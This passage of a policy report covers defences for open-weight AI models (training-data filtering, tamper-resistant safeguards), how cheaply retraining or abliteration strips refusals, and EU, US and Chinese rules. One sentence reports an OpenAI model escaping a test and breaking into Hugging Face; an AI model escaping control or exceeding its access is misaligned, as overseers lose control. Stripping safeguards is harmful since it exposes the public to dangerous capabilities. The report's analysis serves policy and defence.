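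Later work has tried to make filters more precise and their effects more durable. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) filters individual tokens, which avoids wasting whole documents because of a few unwanted passages. In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) also trained models against the unwanted subject, using medicine as a harmless stand-in. After filtering out medical text, they interrupted ordinary training every 50 steps to make the model slightly worse at predicting some of the removed text.

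They then counted how much medical text each model needed before it could predict such text as well as an unfiltered model.

| Size of model (weights) | Filtering alone | Filtering plus active suppression | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 million tokens | 0.39 million tokens | 3 |
| 224 million | 0.12 million | 0.47 million | 4 |
| 521 million | 0.12 million | 1.58 million | 14 |
| 1.03 billion | 0.10 million | 2.09 million | 20 |

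The advantage grew with the size of the model, which is encouraging because most defences get harder to maintain as models improve. But 2.09 million tokens is only about 0.01% of the largest model's training data. The models also got somewhat worse at biology, the most closely related subject in which the researchers wanted to preserve their knowledge.

The figures for filtering alone look far worse than those in *Deep Ignorance*, mostly because the two teams measured different things. A model can quickly learn to predict the style and vocabulary of medical papers, but takes much longer to learn enough facts to pass an exam. A regulator that required "resistance to retraining" would have to specify which kind of learning the model must resist.

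Developers of specialised biology models already filter their training data. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes that the developers of Evo 2, a model trained on genomes, excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals or plants. Other researchers have since retrained the model on the excluded genomes and improved some of its dual-use abilities.

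### Safeguards that survive alteration

A safeguard that nobody could remove would make most of this report's other controls unnecessary, because an altered copy would refuse as often as the original. Researchers have tried many ways to make a finished model's refusals, or its ignorance of dangerous subjects, harder to undo.

The results so far are poor. Developers of these methods often report that their safeguards survive retraining on thousands of harmful examples. But Casper and colleagues found that when other teams attack such safeguards, even the best fail after several hundred steps of retraining. The sturdier ones tend to damage the model's general knowledge or fluency, and some wear off even when a company retrains the model for ordinary business use. Casper and colleagues say it is not yet clear whether safeguards can be made resistant enough to be a meaningful barrier.

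Safeguards that only partly resist removal offer limited protection, because most users of uncensored models download a copy that somebody else has altered. Even if 999 people in a thousand cannot remove a safeguard, they can download the altered model once the remaining person uploads it.

Other researchers want developers to withhold part of the model. A developer might publish most of the weights and run the rest on its own servers, or encrypt the file so that it works only on approved hardware. Casper and colleagues doubt that the encryption methods are practical for large models. A model that needs the developer's permission to run is also not open-weight in the usual sense, and users would lose the privacy and independence that led many of them to choose it. These methods make more sense as a trial stage before full release.

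A law requiring safeguards that nobody can remove would amount to a ban on publishing capable models, at least for now. But developers could already comply with a requirement to attack their own safeguards and publish the results.

### Which harms these requirements could reduce

Filtering training data works for facts that few documents contain. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it does not work for tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime, which a model can pick up from almost any text. Models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to trick into bad behaviour than models trained with it, perhaps because they had learned less about what to avoid.

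| Harm | Testing with safeguards removed | Filtering the training data | Safeguards that survive alteration, if anyone can build them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathogens | Useful, though tests on a screen don't measure laboratory skill | The best case for filtering | Useful |
| Hacking | Useful, because a test can count working exploits | Difficult, because attack and defence need the same knowledge | Useful, but defenders would lose some help |
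| Simple explosives | Of little use, since most capable models would give similar results | Poor, because the chemistry is basic and instructions are widespread | Useful |
| Pornography and insults | Would show only that the model can write them | Poor, because they need no special knowledge | Useful, at a cost to fiction |
| Encouragement of violence | Possible, but with no accepted test | Poor, because agreeableness comes from ordinary text | Useful |

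The two requirements that developers can meet today mainly address pathogens and hacking, where a single attack could do great damage and the model's ability matters most. They would do little to prevent a small model from encouraging a lonely teenager to do something harmful.

### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act has applied since August 2025 to new general-purpose models offered on the EU market, wherever the developer is based. Developers' duties depend partly on how much computation they used to train the model.

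The EU AI Act requires most developers to document their models, explain them to companies that build on them, have a policy on copyright and publish a summary of the training data. It waives the first two duties for developers who give a model away under a genuinely open licence. Neither of the other two concerns whether the model could help a bomber.

The Act is much stricter about models with "systemic risk", which it presumes for any model that took more than 10<sup>25</sup> computing operations to train. Developers of these models must evaluate and reduce the risks, test the models against attack, report serious incidents and keep the models secure. Open models are not exempt from these duties. Developers can show that they comply by following a voluntary code of practice, under which safeguards should be robust enough to withstand attacks, including retraining, given how the developer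 releases the model. Read strictly, this comes close to requiring safeguards that nobody yet knows how to build. A looser reading would allow OpenAI's approach, which is to assume that the safeguards will fail and assess whether the model is still safe enough.

Tse and colleagues explain that someone who alters a model also takes on a developer's duties if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a change generally meets this test if it uses more than a third of the computing that went into the original training.

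Removing safeguards takes far less than a third of the computation used to train the original model. The number of operations needed for training is commonly estimated as six times the number of weights times the number of tokens. Meta's Llama 3.1 8B has about 8 billion weights and was trained on about 15 trillion tokens. Retraining it on 300 million tokens, as many as O'Brien and colleagues used in their attack, would take about 1/50,000 of the operations used in the original training.

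| | Calculation | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 6 × 8 billion × 15 trillion | 7.2 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| The Commission's threshold | One third of that | 2.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Retraining on 300 million tokens | 6 × 8 billion × 300 million | 1.4 × 10<sup>19</sup> |

The threshold is about 17,000 times the computing power used in the retraining. To reach it, the person would have to train the model on another 5 trillion tokens, which would cost far more than any hobbyist could pay. Abliteration generally needs even less computing power than this retraining.

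The Commission chose the amount of computing as its measure because it is easy to count and roughly tracks how much a model has learned. It was trying to spare ordinary businesses that adapt a model to their own documents. The measure fails for uncensored models because a tiny amount of computing can change how a model responds to every dangerous request. The guidelines don't bind the courts, and a lawyer could argue that removing a very capable model's refusals significantly changes its systemic risk, however little computing it takes. That argument would fail for an 8-billion-weight model, because the original model doesn't count as a systemic risk. The Act also covers only models supplied in the course of a commercial activity, and many uploaders could deny that they are engaged in one.

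European law therefore puts nearly all the responsibility on the original developer, and only if the model is large.

### The American dispute of July 2026

The United States has no comparable federal law. In July 2026 it came closer than before to restricting open-weight models, though more because of China than because of uncensored copies.

The dispute began when the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3, an open-weight model that approached the performance of the best American ones. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models* (2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the government could impose sanctions on the Chinese developers of such models. A White House official accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the answers of an Anthropic model, a practice called distillation. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against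 open models* (2026) reports that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and notes that developers of closed models stand to benefit from closer scrutiny of open ones.

Nvidia's letter against restrictions appeared on 24 July and soon had 77 signatories, according to PPC Land. Axios' *Anthropic's lonely island* (2026) describes Anthropic as the only leading laboratory that declined to sign.

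Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied on 27 July that the company had never advocated a ban. He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". Anthropic wants to keep powerful chips from authoritarian governments, stop large-scale distillation, and require safety testing of every sufficiently capable model, open or closed. Amodei worries most about biology, where he thinks an attacker with a good enough model might quickly turn a virus into a weapon, while a defence would take years. He wants tests before release to settle such questions.

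Critics found this inconsistent. The Next Web recalled that when the government restricted Fable 5 in June, Anthropic objected that other companies' models had the same capability. By that reasoning, restricting one kind of model takes it away only from people who obey the rules, as the signatories also argued. The criticism is fair if an equally capable model is already public, but weaker if the model would be the first of its kind that people could download. Testing before release matters most for a model like that.

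The law firm Mishcon de Reya took a middle position, arguing that rules should depend on capability, risk and enforceable controls rather than only on whether a model is open. It added that open models are important for working with confidential data and for authorised security testing.

Amodei and the letter's signatories may disagree less than the argument suggested, because the letter opposed "premature" restrictions and Anthropic opposes a general ban. They mainly disagree about what should happen when a model fails a test. The same test would affect open and closed models differently. A company whose closed model fails can add filters and try again, while filters on an open model are lost once someone downloads it. Required testing could therefore keep some open models off the market even if the law never mentioned openness, and Anthropic, which sells closed models, would gain from that.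 This commercial interest is a good reason to have somebody else write the tests and set the pass mark, though it doesn't make Anthropic's argument wrong.

### What the American bills would do

The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced on 23 July, would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical means to slow, suspend or fully shut down a model, according to *US bill would let DHS shut down 'rogue' AI models* (Stan, 2026). It would also let the government order shutdowns. The bill followed an incident in which an OpenAI model escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face.

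The effect of this duty on downloadable models depends almost entirely on whether it covers copies that other people run. If it does, no developer above the bill's thresholds could legally publish weights, so the bill would in effect ban large open releases. If it covers only the developer's own servers, the developer can publish the weights, but the switch won't affect copies that others run. Congress would do better to settle this in the bill's text than to leave it to a court.

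Senate negotiators have discussed a different bill. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) described it in September, before any text was public. Developers of the most advanced models would have to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophe. The government could block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Senator Schiff's MONITOR Act goes further and would require approval in every case.

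A power to block a release suits open-weight models better than a shutdown order does, because officials would use it while the developer still had the only copy. A mistaken block would also be easier to correct, since a court could let the developer publish a few months later. However, a court might treat the power as a prior restraint on speech.

None of these proposals is law. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess catastrophic risks, but it doesn't require permission to release a model. All four measures concern the most advanced models, but 10a Labs found that 41 percent of uncensored uploads had only 3 to 8 billion weights.

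### Developers in other countries

An American law would not bind the developers of many models that people uncensor. Of the uncensored uploads that 10a Labs examined, 57 percent descended from Western models and 38 percent from Chinese ones. The Chinese share of new uploads rose from 1 percent in early 2024 to 55 percent in the second quarter of 2025, and has since stayed between 43 and 51 percent.

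"Western" includes the French company Mistral. Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma made up about 69 percent of the Western uploads with a known ancestor, so these two American families account for roughly 39 percent of the total, about the same share as all the Chinese models together.

If Congress stopped American companies from releasing new weights, uploaders would probably turn to the models that were still available. 10a Labs attributes the growth in the Chinese share mainly to the popularity of Alibaba's Qwen models, not to any preference for China. Some of the most prolific uploaders still work mostly with Western models, but they could easily switch. Old American models would also remain available.

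The limit is even clearer for the most capable models. GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 are Chinese, so an American testing law would not have applied to either developer at home. The American government could punish such companies in other ways. SiliconANGLE reports that the Commerce Department considered putting several Chinese laboratories on the Entity List, a trade blacklist that would have stopped American companies from using their models without a licence. That would have hurt the laboratories' business and deprived law-abiding firms of cheap models, but a criminal could still have downloaded the files.

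American rules could still have some effect abroad. If the best open-weight models were American, testing them before release would delay public access to dangerous abilities. Today, testing would cause that delay only when an American company was about to release an open-weight model better than the Chinese ones, which trail the best closed models by about four months in hacking ability.

China has few binding rules on open release. Its 2023 regulation on generative AI covers services that companies offer to the public in China, and mainly concerns political and other forbidden content. A foreigner who downloads a Chinese model's weights is not using such a service. Tse and colleagues describe guidance from TC260, the national committee for cybersecurity standards, which asks developers and open-source communities to agree on common rules, warn users about risks and state which uses they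 prohibit. A statement of prohibited uses does little more than warn users, because nothing in the model file enforces it. Tse and colleagues acknowledge that altered copies uploaded by others often omit such conditions.

The framework that Z.ai wrote with Concordia AI is more demanding than the official guidance because developers who follow it are expected to consider uncensored variants and withhold a model that crosses a red line. But it is voluntary, and Z.ai would apply it to its own products while its competitors have promised nothing. Alibaba, whose Qwen family accounts for 80 percent of the uncensored uploads with a known Chinese ancestor, did not help write it.
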